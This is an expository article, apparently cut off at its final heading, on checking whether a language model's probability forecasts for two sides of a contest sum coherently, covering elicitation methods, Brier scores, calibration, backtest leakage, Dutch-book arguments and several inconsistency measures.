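# Coherence of language model forecasts when a contest is asked about from each side

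## Probability forecasts and the two questions a contest allows

Users can ask a language model for the probability that a future event will happen. Suppose players A and B meet in a tennis final, which one of them must win. A user asks "Will A win?" and the model answers 60%. In a separate session, where the model can't see the first conversation, a user asks "Will B win?" and the model answers 55%. Each answer seems reasonable for a close match, but the two probabilities add up to 115%, when they should add up to 100% because exactly one player will win.

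A side question asks whether a named contestant will win, and the answer is yes or no. A side swap asks about the same contest again but names the other contestant. Let p be the model's probability that A wins and q its probability that B wins, each taken from its own side question. The excess is d = p + q − 1. If p = 0.60 and q = 0.55, the excess is 0.15. It is negative when the two probabilities add up to less than one. The excess should be zero whenever the two questions are complementary, meaning that exactly one of them must resolve yes.

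Model forecasters are now good enough for people to rely on them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had trailed by about 20 points. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), specialised forecasting systems match or beat the best humans on conventional questions, and general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind those systems.

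### Getting a probability out of a model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one. A researcher can therefore take a forecast from the text the model writes or from the probabilities it assigns to tokens. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) used both. It asked the model for a yes or a no and a likelihood rating from 1 to 10, and rescaled the rating to lie between 0 and 1. It also averaged the probabilities that the model had assigned to the tokens of its own answer. That average measures how sure the model was of its wording, which is not quite the same as the chance of the event. For example, a model can be nearly certain to write "60%". Both p and q are stated numbers, which users see and which are easier to compare with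 human forecasts because people state numbers too.

The prompt usually specifies the form of the answer. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four models whether cancer trials would run to completion, and required the last line of each reply to contain a whole number from 0 to 100. The program that collected the replies read only that line. An earlier version took the first number in short replies and the last in long ones, so it misread some replies that opened with a trial code. Models commonly reason in writing before they give a number. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, gave the model one worked example of such reasoning, asked it each question several times and kept the median answer.

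They repeated the question because models choose tokens partly at random, so the answer varies. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, but Fluri and colleagues point out that OpenAI's models did not always repeat themselves even at temperature zero. Fezzi sent identical prompts six times for 150 trials and found that a typical forecast moved by about 2 percentage points (the median standard deviation was 1.8 to 2.2 for every model). The median does not reveal that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash jumped between 0 and 100 on 21% of those trials. If the steadier models' tennis forecasts vary about as much as their trial forecasts, a fresh session on "Will A win?" might well return 58% or 62%. An excess of two or three points in a single pair of answers would then mean little, but fifteen points would be much more than this variation usually produces.

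It also matters whether the model is asked the questions separately or together. Under separate elicitation, each question has its own session, as in the tennis example. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) mostly used this method in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. Each query asked about one possible range of a stock's next-day return, and the model could not see the other queries or their answers, because in real use different questions come from users who share no context. Under joint elicitation, the model gives all the probabilities in one reply. Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM-SoccerArena* for the 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup, asking for the probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win after 90 minutes. A program checked that the three summed to one, rescaled them if they were slightly off, and allowed at most one repair request for other invalid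 replies. This procedure is sensible for scoring match forecasts, but it makes the stored probabilities sum to one by construction, so they cannot show what the model would have answered if two users had asked about the two teams separately.

### Brier score, calibration and coherence

The most common measure of a probability forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over all the questions. The outcome counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and lower scores are better. If A wins the final, the forecast of 60% for A scores (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16, and the forecast of 55% for B scores (0.55 − 0)² = 0.3025. If B wins, the scores are 0.36 and 0.2025. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

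A score is hard to interpret without a baseline. If an event happens with frequency b, a forecaster who always answers b has an expected score of b(1 − b). For a 5% event that is only 0.0475, even though the forecaster has no insight into any particular case. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) therefore compares each model with a constant forecast at the overall rate of yes answers. In Fezzi's data, DeepSeek ranked the trials clearly better than chance but scored 0.223, worse than the 0.193 of a constant forecast. It answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials, and each of those answers that was wrong received the worst possible score of 1.

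Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predicted outcomes occur. Suppose a model assigns a 60% chance of winning to one contestant in each of fifty matches. The model is calibrated at that level if thirty of those contestants win, and overconfident if only twenty do. Researchers usually sort forecasts into bins by stated probability and make this comparison within each bin, so they need many resolved questions.

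A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still nearly useless. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals and the question, for each, whether he will become Pope. A forecaster who answers 1% for every cardinal is perfectly calibrated, since one in a hundred succeeds. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual Pope, and about 0.5% to each of the other 95. These answers are worse calibrated, because one in five front-runners succeeds (20%, not 10%), but they are plainly more useful.

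The Brier score agrees. Taking "about 0.5%" as exactly that, the uniform forecaster scores 0.0099 and the informed one 0.0085. A standard decomposition, which Li and colleagues also use, shows where the difference comes from:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is a penalty for miscalibration, measured as the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency in each bin. Resolution is the credit for separating cases with different frequencies. Uncertainty depends only on how balanced the outcomes are, so it is 0.0099 for both forecasters. The uniform forecaster has zero reliability penalty and zero resolution. The informed one has a reliability penalty of about 0.0005 and a resolution of 0.0019. Calibration is only one part of the score, so a forecaster can be slightly less calibrated and still score better overall.

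A set of stated probabilities is coherent if it agrees with at least one probability distribution. For the tennis final, any distribution gives A some probability x and gives B 1 − x. No value of x yields both 0.60 and 0.55, so that pair is incoherent. The pair 0.60 and 0.40 is coherent, and so is 0.99 and 0.01, even if A then loses. Andrews and Sarkar give the extreme case of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by precisely 150% and is still perfectly coherent. They add that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may or may not reflect anything one would want to call its beliefs. It is also a property of a set of answers, not of any single answer, so 55% alone is not incoherent.

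These are three different properties, and in the conclave example the informed forecaster has the better Brier score but worse calibration and slightly incoherent answers. Exactly one cardinal will be chosen, so the hundred probabilities must sum to one to be coherent. The uniform forecaster's do, but the informed forecaster's sum to 5 × 0.10 + 95 × 0.005 = 0.975.

### Why test without outcomes

Both the Brier score and calibration require known outcomes. Ideally, researchers would ask a model open questions, wait for events to settle them and then score the answers, but this can take months or years, by which time newer models may have replaced the one being tested. Researchers therefore often backtest, which means asking about events that have already happened and instructing the model to answer as of an earlier date. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways in which backtesting can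 reveal the answer, sometimes through the choice of question. "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" was a fair question in 2021, but a forecaster who knows that the test takes place in 2025 can infer that the answer is no, because the examiner already has the answer and she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

The more general danger is that the model's training data included the outcome. Fezzi gave the four models only the design of each past trial, without title or registry number, and they returned the exact eight-digit number for between 43% and 69% of the trials. They also returned many of the outcomes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, GPT-5.5 scored 0.844 on the old trials and 0.647 on trials whose status became final after its training data ended. Some of that drop may be because the later trials were harder, so it doesn't measure memory alone.

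Researchers cannot tell from the scores alone how much memory helped. The usual check compares a model's performance on questions from before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, ran a version of this check on five leading models, using only questions that had resolved after each model's cutoff, and four of the five still looked contaminated. They explain that a model legitimately knows more about the period close to its cutoff, which produces the same pattern as leaked answers. They prove that forecasts and outcomes alone cannot separate the two, so the researcher needs something from outside, such as a comparable model known to be clean. Even a partial leak can improve a score disproportionately. Suppose that an honest forecast for A is 0.60, and that a half-remembered report of A's victory pulls it halfway to 1, to 0.80. The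 Brier score falls from 0.16 to 0.04, which is three quarters of the improvement that a forecast of 1 would have given.

A coherence check does not require an outcome, so the excess of 0.15 can be measured before the match, and a similar excess could be measured for an election ten years away. For this reason, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built a set of 3,000 checks on forecasts that resolve in 2028. They also had in mind new kinds of question that have no suitable past cases, as was true of pandemics before 2020. Some risk from leakage remains, however. A model that has memorized A's victory can answer 100% and 0%, which is coherent, so swapping the sides on an old final may make a model look more coherent than it is on future matches.

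The idea of checking answers against each other is older than language models. Software engineers call it metamorphic testing. When nobody knows the correct output of a program, the tester runs it more than once and checks a relation that the outputs must satisfy. A tester who does not know the sine of 37.2 degrees can still check that a program returns the same value for 142.8 degrees. Others had already applied the method to machine learning, for instance to see whether a classifier's output changes when the input changes only in form. Fluri and colleagues present their 2023 framework as an instance of metamorphic testing for cases where humans cannot determine the truth, not merely cases where it is hard to obtain. They were concerned with models that outperform people, because no human can mark such a model's individual decisions right or wrong. They devised checks for chess engines,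 legal judgments and forecasts. A mirrored chess position should receive the same evaluation, and a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. One of their checks on forecasts asked about an event and about its negation. A side swap is similar, except that neither question contains a "not".

If the relation being checked must hold and the answers violate it, at least one of the answers is wrong, though the check can't identify which. Answers that pass may still contain errors that this particular check doesn't detect. Fluri and colleagues mainly used constraints that hold without exception, accepting that they would miss some faults so that they could trust the ones they found. For the tennis final, the constraint is that A or B must win and that both sessions concern the same match under the same rules.

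## Which pairs of questions must sum to one

For any two events, the two separate probabilities add up to the probability that at least one event happens plus the probability that both do. Paleka and colleagues use this identity as one of their ten consistency checks. For "Will A win?" and "Will B win?", it fixes the excess of any coherent forecaster:

d = P(both questions resolve yes) − P(neither question resolves yes)

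The probabilities that A wins and that B wins must sum to one if exactly one of them must win, with no draw or other result possible. Both questions must also have the same resolution rule and deadline, because otherwise "win" means something different in each. The model must answer both from the same information, because otherwise its two forecasts describe different states of knowledge.

New information can produce the excess in the tennis example without any error by the model. Suppose the model gives A 60% on Monday, A hurts a wrist on Tuesday, and on Wednesday the model reads the news and gives B 55%. It would have given B 40% on Monday and A 45% on Wednesday, so its forecasts are coherent on each day, yet p + q is 115%. Sessions on the same day can also differ if the model has web access. When Schröder and colleagues switched web search on, they observed a search in only 84.5% of forecasts,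 so the injury report might turn up in only one of the two sessions. A tester checking whether the model contradicts itself should turn search off or paste the same articles into both prompts. Leaving search on tests the whole system, and an excess may then come from what the searches returned.

### Draws, other candidates and matches without a result

Two contestants can occasionally both win, as when two racing drivers tie for first place. In that case, under its house rules for Massachusetts, the bookmaker BetMGM (2025) pays each backer at full odds on half the stake, so the tie counts as half a win for each driver. A yes-or-no question cannot resolve as half a win. If "Will this driver finish first?" resolves yes for both drivers in a tie, coherent forecasts for the two drivers sum to one plus the probability of a tie.

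League football matches often end in a draw. At the 2026 World Cup, 27.9% of matches were level after 90 minutes, according to Schröder and colleagues. Suppose a model gives A a 45% chance of winning (p), B a 27% chance (q), and the draw 28%. Then p + q is 0.72, and the remaining 0.28 is the probability of a draw. Coherence requires only that p + q be at most one, which is a weaker test than requiring it to equal one. A sum of 1.05 must be an error, but a sum of 0.99 passes even though it leaves an implausible 1% for the draw.

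If the model is also asked "Will the match end in a draw?", the three answers must sum to exactly one. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) instead asked people and models for the probability that the first player wins given that the game does not end in a draw, and then for the probability of a draw. In the football example, A's probability of winning given no draw is 0.45 / 0.72, or 62.5%, and B's is 37.5%. These two must sum to one, so a side swap is a valid test of coherence if both questions include the condition.

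In knockout football, a match can be level after 90 minutes, but one team still advances. Schröder and colleagues therefore asked for each team's chance of advancing as well as the 90-minute probabilities. The two teams' chances of advancing must sum to one, without a draw probability. The table continues the example and assumes that each team is equally likely to advance after a draw.

| Result | Probability | A wins in 90 minutes? | B wins in 90 minutes? | A advances? | B advances? |
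|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins in 90 minutes | 45% | yes | no | yes | no |
| Draw, then A goes through | 14% | no | no | yes | no |
| Draw, then B goes through | 14% | no | no | no | yes |
| B wins in 90 minutes | 27% | no | yes | no | yes |

In every row, exactly one of the two questions about advancing resolves yes, so they are complementary, at 59% and 41%. Pairing "Will A win in 90 minutes?" with "Will B advance?" gives 45% + 41% = 86%, because neither resolves yes if A advances after a draw. "Will A beat B?" could mean either winning in 90 minutes or advancing, and a model might read it one way in one session and the other way in the next.

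In elections, as in league football, the chances of the two main contenders can sum to less than 100% but not more. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who assigns 60% to each of the two main parties in a US presidential election. That is an error because the two parties cannot both win. A sum of 90% can be coherent, because the other 10% may belong to an independent. If no independent has a realistic chance, 90% is a poor forecast but still coherent. The required total also depends on how many contestants can succeed. The 48 World Cup teams' chances of reaching the semi-finals must sum to four, and for two teams in different quarters of the draw the sum can be anything from zero to two.

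Tennis has no draws, but players sometimes retire injured. According to the help pages of Underdog, a sports-prediction company, under one set of rules the contract on the player who advances wins and the contract on the opponent loses, even if the opponent withdrew before the match began. The exchange Kalshi instead settles the affected contracts at the last fair price, so a contract on player A might pay 58 cents on the dollar. BetMGM's general rules require at least one completed set. If A retires after five games, then depending on the rules, B may win, both bets may be void, or each contract may pay a fraction of a dollar.

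The two probabilities in a side swap must sum to one even when a player might retire, as long as both questions count the advancing player as the winner. If both require a completed match, neither resolves yes after a retirement, and the sum falls short of one by the chance of a retirement. If only the question about A counts a win by retirement, the shortfall is the chance that A retires. These shortfalls are small in most matches, perhaps smaller than the ordinary variation between sessions, but they always lower the sum, so averaging over many matches does not remove them.

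Whether the two probabilities must sum to one also depends on how the rules treat a cancelled match. "Will A win on Sunday?" and "Will B win on Sunday?" both resolve no if the match is cancelled or rain moves it to Monday. BetMGM cancels bets on most matches that move to another day but keeps them open for tournaments with fixed dates, including tennis tournaments. Under the rules on Underdog's pages, a cancelled tennis match settles at the last fair price.

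When a bet can be refunded, the two sides' chances of winning sum to less than one, but their fair prices still sum to one. In a point-spread bet, the favourite must win by more than a stated margin, and BetMGM refunds everyone if the result lands exactly on it. Suppose A is the favourite by 3 points, with a 48% chance of winning by more than 3, an 8% chance of winning by exactly 3, and a 44% chance of doing worse. The probabilities that each side's bet wins sum to 92%. Let x be the fair price of a bet on A that pays 1 if it wins and returns x if the bookmaker refunds it. Then x = 0.48 + 0.08x, so x = 0.48 / 0.92, or about 52%, and the fair price for the other side is about 48%. These prices sum to one because they are the probabilities of each side's bet winning given that no refund occurs. Paleka and colleagues treat conditional questions similarly. If the condition fails, the question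 resolves to "None" and does not affect the score. A tester can also avoid the problem by setting the margin at 3.5 points, which no result can match.

### Changes that resemble a side swap

Several other changes to a question look like a side swap but carry different requirements.

| Change | Example | Coherent answer, if "Will A win?" got p |
|---|---|---|
| Side swap | "Will B win?" | 1 − p, if the questions are complementary |
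| Negation | "Will A fail to win?" | 1 − p |
| Paraphrase | "Will A come out on top?" | p |
| Order reversal | "B meets A. Will A win?" in place of "A meets B. Will A win?" | p, if the order carries no information |
| Role change | "You support A. Will A win?" | not determined by p |

A question and its negation are complementary because of what the words mean. "Will A fail to win?" covers a draw, a cancellation and a third candidate's victory, so it needs no assumption about those results. Asking whether the other side, B, will win is complementary only if the rules of the contest allow no result other than a win for A or B. A negation need not contain a negative word. Fluri and colleagues, for example, paired a question on whether women will hold over half of US Senate seats in 2035 with one on whether they will hold half or less.

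A paraphrase can easily change the event a question describes. Fluri and colleagues had GPT-4 write three paraphrases for each of 104 questions and removed the invalid ones by hand, but they warn that some of the rest might still describe different events. In one of their examples, the original question is whether the Cavendish variety's share of banana exports will fall below 50% "by 2035", and the paraphrase uses "before 2035". On one common reading, a fall during 2035 would satisfy only the original.

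If A and B are the only possible winners, "A fails to win" and "B wins" are the same event in different words. A side swap is therefore a negation plus a rewording. Let n be the model's answer to "Will A fail to win?". Then:

d = (p + n − 1) + (q − n)

The term p + n − 1 is the error on the negation, and q − n is the error on the rewording. If p = 0.60 and q = 0.55, an n of 0.40 would mean that the model negates correctly and the whole excess of 0.15 comes from the rewording. An n of 0.55 would mean that the whole excess comes from the negation. The errors can also cancel. A model that answers 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40 for p, n and q has an excess of zero, although its errors are 0.10 on the negation and −0.10 on the rewording. The sum p + q is not enough to distinguish these cases, so a tester has to ask the negated question too to locate the error. Using "Will B fail to win?" as the negated question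 may divide the same excess differently.

Reversing the order of the names without changing the side leaves the question about the same event. Andrews and Sarkar did something similar with prompts that described two stocks as A and B. They ran each test twice, exchanging the labels the second time, and averaged the results. The natural way to swap sides is to change "Will A beat B?" to "Will B beat A?", which reverses the order of the names and also names a different winner.

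Chess allows a cleaner swap. Fluri and colleagues mirrored positions by exchanging the two players' arrangements of pieces and keeping everything else, such as castling rights, fixed. A chess position contains everything that bears on its value, so no unstated factor could have changed, whereas a one-line question about a match leaves the model to assume much more.

### Answering as one side's supporter

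A tester might ask the model to answer as A's supporter when the question is about A, and as B's supporter when it is about B. Andrews (2026) argues in *Revealed Rationality* that coherence checks apply to assessments by a single agent, and one language model can play many agents, so it is not clear that answers given in different roles should sum to one. Andrews therefore suggests fixing a role for each batch of questions, such as a forecaster of weather probabilities, and testing coherence within that role. Andrews and Sarkar followed this advice, giving the model the same forecaster instruction in every query of their baseline test.

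Coherent answers must come from the same probability distribution, but a model may use a different distribution for each supporter it plays. Suppose that the model gives A 65% and B 35% when speaking as A's supporter, and A 40% and B 60% when speaking as B's supporter. Each pair sums to 100%, so the model is coherent in each role. Adding each supporter's forecast for their own side gives 65% + 60% = 125%. The excess of 25 percentage points equals the difference between the two supporters' forecasts for A (65% − 40%), so it measures how far the role moves the forecast. Testing the coherence of role-played forecasts therefore requires all four answers, summed separately for each supporter.

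Arguably, a supporter asked for an honest probability has the same evidence as anybody else and should give the same number. That may be a fair demand, especially for roles such as economist and statistician that carry no loyalty, but requiring that the role make no difference goes beyond coherence and needs its own argument. If the prompt only mentions which side the user supports, however, the model's role stays the same and the user's loyalty is no evidence about the match, so p should not change.

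Even when the role is kept fixed, the result may not hold in another role. Andrews cites work by Wen (2025) in which assigning expert personas to models made their choices under a budget substantially less consistent with a standard axiom of rational choice.

### The venue trap

The order of the names can show which team is at home. Football fixtures normally put the home team first, while American sports usually put the visitors first, as in "Bears at Packers". Reuters' guide *Sports Event Slugs* puts the home team first in its story labels if there is one, so even text about the same sport does not follow a single convention.

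Suppose two basketball teams, A and B, are equally good and the home team wins 55% of the time. A model that takes the first team named as the home team will answer 55% to both "Will A beat B?" and "Will B beat A?", for a total of 110%. If it takes the first team as the visitor, it will answer 45% both times, for a total of 90%. Both pairs of answers are coherent, because the two questions in each pair are about different games. A tester who pools sports with different naming conventions might see the excess and the shortfall cancel.

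BetMGM counts a market that lists the home team as the away team among its "obvious errors", for which it may void bets or settle the winning ones at a corrected price. At neutral venues the order of the teams may mean nothing, and the data provider SportsDataIO warns that sources sometimes disagree about which team to list as home. Schröder and colleagues labelled the teams "Home/listed first team" and "Away/listed second team" and gave the venue on a separate line. The venue line matters at a World Cup, where most teams play outside their own country and the word "home" could otherwise suggest an advantage that doesn't exist.

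### Writing a valid pair

1. Write one description of the contest, with the competition, the date and the venue, and say who is at home or that nobody is. Use it unchanged in both prompts, and change only the name in the final question.
2. List every possible result, including draws, ties for first place, retirements, disqualifications, postponements, cancellations and wins by anyone else. Mark which question resolves yes in each case, as in the knockout table. Every row needs exactly one yes. If a row has none, change the rule, add a question for that result, or make both questions conditional on its not happening.
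3. Compare the full resolution texts as well as the titles. One question that Paleka and colleagues reproduce asks in its title whether SpaceX will land people on Mars "before 2030", but its detailed criteria allow until 31 December 2030. Another resolves to no if the public evidence is unclear. That clause is harmless in a single question, but in both halves of a side swap it lets both resolve no.
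4. Have someone else check the pair. Paleka and colleagues used a second model call to reject pairs whose criteria were not true negations of each other. Of more than 500 questions they had collected from forecasting sites, only 242 passed an earlier check for clarity and for agreement between title and text.
5. Keep the model version, the settings, the assigned role and the available information the same, and run the two sessions close together in time.

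For the tennis final, both prompts could begin: "A and B are due to play the final at a neutral venue on 14 June. The champion is the player whom the tournament officially records as champion by 30 June, including after a retirement, withdrawal or disqualification." One prompt would then end with "If the tournament records either player as sole champion by that date, will it be A?" and the other with the same question about B.

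## Measuring the mismatch as a guaranteed betting profit

If the model's probabilities were prices, a bettor could collect the excess of 0.15 in the tennis example as a guaranteed profit. Suppose a ticket on either player pays 1 if that player wins and nothing otherwise, and anyone may buy or sell tickets at the model's probabilities. A bettor who sells half a ticket on each player receives 0.30 for A and 0.275 for B. Exactly one player wins, so the bettor pays out 0.50 and keeps 0.075, half the excess. A set of bets at the forecaster's own probabilities that makes a profit whatever happens is called a Dutch book.

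### De Finetti's theorem

Bruno de Finetti connected Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a profit, with coherence in work published in 1937 and 1974. Andrews states the theorem for a finite set of events: no Dutch book exists against a set of stated probabilities if and only if those probabilities agree with at least one probability distribution. A tester can therefore search for profitable bets instead of a distribution, and if even the best set of bets guarantees no profit, the answers are consistent with the laws of probability.

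For two complementary questions, the proof only requires writing out the bets. Let s be the number of tickets on A that the bettor buys and t the number on B, with negative numbers for tickets sold. The bettor's profit is:

if A wins: s(1 − p) − tq

if B wins: t(1 − q) − sp

If p + q = 1, substituting 1 − p for q turns the two profits into (s − t)(1 − p) and −(s − t)p. They can't both be positive, because s − t has a plus sign in one and a minus sign in the other, so there is no Dutch book. If p + q is more than 1, selling one ticket on each player (s = t = −1) earns the excess, p + q − 1, whoever wins. If p + q is less than 1, buying one ticket on each player earns 1 − p − q whoever wins. A Dutch book therefore exists exactly when the excess is not zero.

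The general proof has the same two halves. First, if the answers agree with some probability distribution, every combination of tickets has an expected profit of zero under that distribution, so none can make a profit in every outcome. Second, the coherent sets of answers form a convex region, which for the tennis final is the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Incoherent answers lie outside this region, so a flat boundary can separate them from it, and the coefficients in the boundary's equation give the number of each ticket to trade for a guaranteed profit. In p + q = 1, the coefficients of p and q are equal, so the bettor trades equal numbers of tickets on A and B.

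The theorem establishes only whether a guaranteed profit exists. The size of that profit does not yet measure the mismatch, because it grows with the number of tickets sold, and a bettor who sells a million tickets on each player makes 150,000. Profit can serve as a measure only if there is a limit on how much the bettor can bet.

### A cap on the stakes

Andrews and Sarkar cap the total number of tickets at one. Let p₁, …, pₙ be the stated probabilities of n events, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it does not. The bettor chooses a stake bᵢ on each event, negative for a sale, and the measure is:

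arbitrage profit = max over b with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1 of [ min over outcomes j of Σ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ]

The inner minimum is the bettor's profit in the worst outcome, and the bettor chooses stakes to maximise it. This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that software solves exactly. For the tennis final, the best stakes are −½ and −½, which give a guaranteed profit of 0.075. For any complementary pair, the maximum guaranteed profit is |d|/2.

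In one example from *Dutch Books for Language Models*, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's next-day return would be between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 0.3833 that it would be between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would be between −1 and 1. The last probability should equal the sum of the first two, but it is 0.0334 too high. A bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one makes 0.0111 whatever the stock does. The profit is the gap divided by the number of bets, which is three here and two in a side swap, so equal gaps can produce different profits.

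The same number also has a meaning that does not involve betting. It is the smallest adjustment that would make the answers coherent, where the size of an adjustment is the largest change to any single answer:

arbitrage profit = min over coherent forecasts c of [ max over i of |cᵢ − pᵢ| ]

In the tennis example, the two answers must come down by 0.15 in total. Lowering each by 0.075 keeps the larger change as small as possible and gives 0.525 for A and 0.475 for B. The value for A is the symmetrised forecast m = (p + 1 − q)/2.

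To show that the two definitions agree, suppose an opponent picks the outcome after seeing the bettor's stakes. The opponent gains nothing by picking a probability distribution over outcomes instead, because some single outcome is always at least as bad for the bettor. The minimax theorem then lets us reverse the order of play. If the opponent commits to a coherent forecast first, the bettor's best reply is to put the whole stake on the event where that forecast differs most from the stated price, for an expected profit equal to that difference. The opponent therefore chooses the coherent forecast with the smallest maximum difference. Dragonevskiy (2026) gives this proof in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* and traces the equivalence to statisticians and logicians who established it between 2002 and 2015, before anyone applied it to language models.

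If a model rounds coherent probabilities to whole percentages, each answer moves by at most 0.005, so by the distance form, rounding alone cannot produce a profit above 0.005. Andrews and Sarkar asked for four decimal places, which lowers that limit to 0.00005.

*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) instead divides the profit by the forecaster's initial wealth. It considers a forecaster whose current valuation of a payoff differs from the valuation it expects to hold after an update. The largest share of the forecaster's wealth that a bettor can be sure of taking is D/(1 + D), where D is the total variation distance between the two distributions involved (half the sum of the absolute differences). Similarly, in the tennis final, someone who spends all their money on pairs of tickets at 1.15 a pair gets back 1 for each pair, and so loses 0.15/1.15, or 13%. The same two answers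 yield a loss of 0.15 per pair of tickets, 0.075 per ticket or 13% of wealth, so readers can't interpret a reported profit unless they know what it was divided by.

### Prices that move

Paleka and colleagues limit the bettor differently, by letting prices move as the bettor trades. They treat each answer as the opening price of a logarithmic market maker, a trading mechanism that the economist Robin Hanson proposed for prediction markets. It always quotes a price, which rises as people buy and falls as they sell. With the subsidy set to 1, a trader who moves the price of a question from p₀ to p₁ earns:

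if the question resolves yes: log p₁ − log p₀

if it resolves no: log(1 − p₁) − log(1 − p₀)

Logarithms here are natural. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) explains that each trader receives the logarithmic score of the new price minus that of the old one, so the market's sponsor can lose only a limited amount. For a yes-or-no question that opens at 50%, the limit is log 2, or about 0.69.

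Suppose the bettor moves the price of A's question from 0.60 to r and the price of B's question from 0.55 to 1 − r. If A wins, A's question resolves yes and B's resolves no. The total profit is:

if A wins: log(r / 0.60) + log(r / 0.45)

if B wins: log((1 − r) / 0.40) + log((1 − r) / 0.55)

A higher r raises the profit if A wins and lowers it if B wins, so the guaranteed profit is greatest where the two are equal. That happens when (r / (1 − r))² = (0.60 × 0.45) / (0.40 × 0.55), which gives r ≈ 0.526 and a profit of about 0.023 whoever wins. The same steps with p and q in place of the numbers give Paleka and colleagues' formula:

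V = −2 log( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

The repaired price of 0.526 is also an average, taken in log-odds. The model has in effect quoted two prices for A, 0.60 when asked about A and 1 − 0.55 = 0.45 when asked about B. The log-odds of a probability x are log(x / (1 − x)), which is 0.405 for 0.60 and −0.201 for 0.45. Their mean, 0.102, converts back to a probability of 0.526. The symmetrised forecast of 0.525 is the ordinary average of the same two prices, and the two averages hardly differ when the prices are near 50%.

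V grows roughly with the square of the excess, d. When d is small, V ≈ d² / (4m(1 − m)), so reducing the excess from ten points to one divides V by about a hundred.

The answer to the question about A implies the distribution (0.60, 0.40) over the two players, and the answer about B implies (0.45, 0.55). V is known in statistics as the Rényi divergence of order ½ between these distributions, and *On the Renyi Divergence, Joint Range of Relative Entropies* (2015) gives it in the same form. Rényi divergences are a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are. According to *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012), the divergence is symmetric only at order ½, which suits a side swap because there is no reason to treat either answer as the reference.

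### The excess in standard deviations

Paleka and colleagues also propose a "frequentist" measure, which compares the excess with sampling noise. Imagine a forecaster who simulates the final 400 times and reports the share of simulations that A won, then runs 400 new simulations for the question about B. If A's true chance is 60%, the reported share has a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400), or 2.4 percentage points. Such a forecaster's two answers would rarely sum to exactly one, although nothing is wrong with the simulator. The measure is:

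v = |p + q − 1| / √( p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + 0.001 )

The 0.001 prevents division by zero when both answers are 0 or 1. For the tennis final, v = 0.15 / 0.699 ≈ 0.215. Dividing v by 0.05, which is 1/√400, converts it to about 4.3 standard deviations. Paleka and colleagues count a mismatch as a violation when it exceeds 2.58 standard deviations, the limit of a 99% interval, or v = 0.129.

They chose 400 simulations to set how strict the test is, not to describe any model's actual noise. The resulting 2.4 points is close to the typical variation that Fezzi measured, but far too small for a model as erratic as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was in that experiment. A tester who wants to rule out noise therefore still has to repeat the questions.

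### Mismatches near 0 and 1

The table applies the measures to the tennis final and to four other pairs of answers.

| p | q | Excess d | Profit per unit staked, \|d\|/2 | Market-maker profit V | Frequentist measure v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.023 | 0.215 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| 0.89 | 0.01 | −0.10 | 0.050 | 0.057 | 0.303 |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 0.014 |
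| 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.096 |

The pairs (0.50, 0.60) and (0.89, 0.01) both have sums that differ from 1 by 0.10, so the linear measure gives them the same score. V is more than five times as large for the second pair, which is closer to the extremes. Paleka and colleagues consider equal scores for such pairs counter-intuitive in many applications, which is one of their reasons for replacing the mostly linear scores that Fluri and colleagues had used.

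Whether the extra weight is right depends on what the forecast is for. The answers 0.89 and 0.01 put B's chance at either 11% or 1%. If these were instead estimates of the risk that a dam will fail, a town that evacuates when the risk is above 5% would evacuate at 11% but not at 1%, whereas it would evacuate at both 40% and 50%. People tend to act on rare disasters at low probabilities because the losses are large, so a measure for such forecasts should be sensitive to ratios, as V is. A user who only wants to know the favourite needs a measure that gives more weight to disagreements near 50%. In the tennis example, the question about A makes A the favourite at 60%, and the question about B makes B the favourite at 55%. V gives this disagreement less than half the weight of the one between 11% and 1%, even though the latter leaves the favourite unchanged.

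Extra weight near the extremes also magnifies rounding errors. The last row of the table shows a model that answers 100% and 1%, which might be 99.5% and 0.5% rounded up. V is as large for this one-point excess as for the ten-point excess of (0.50, 0.60). If a model answers 100% to both questions, V is infinite, whereas the linear measure never exceeds 0.5 for a pair. One infinite V makes the average over a test infinite too. A tester who uses V on a model that often answers 0 or 100 therefore has to decide in advance how far to move those answers away from the extremes, and that choice can largely determine the result.

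### What a pass threshold tolerates

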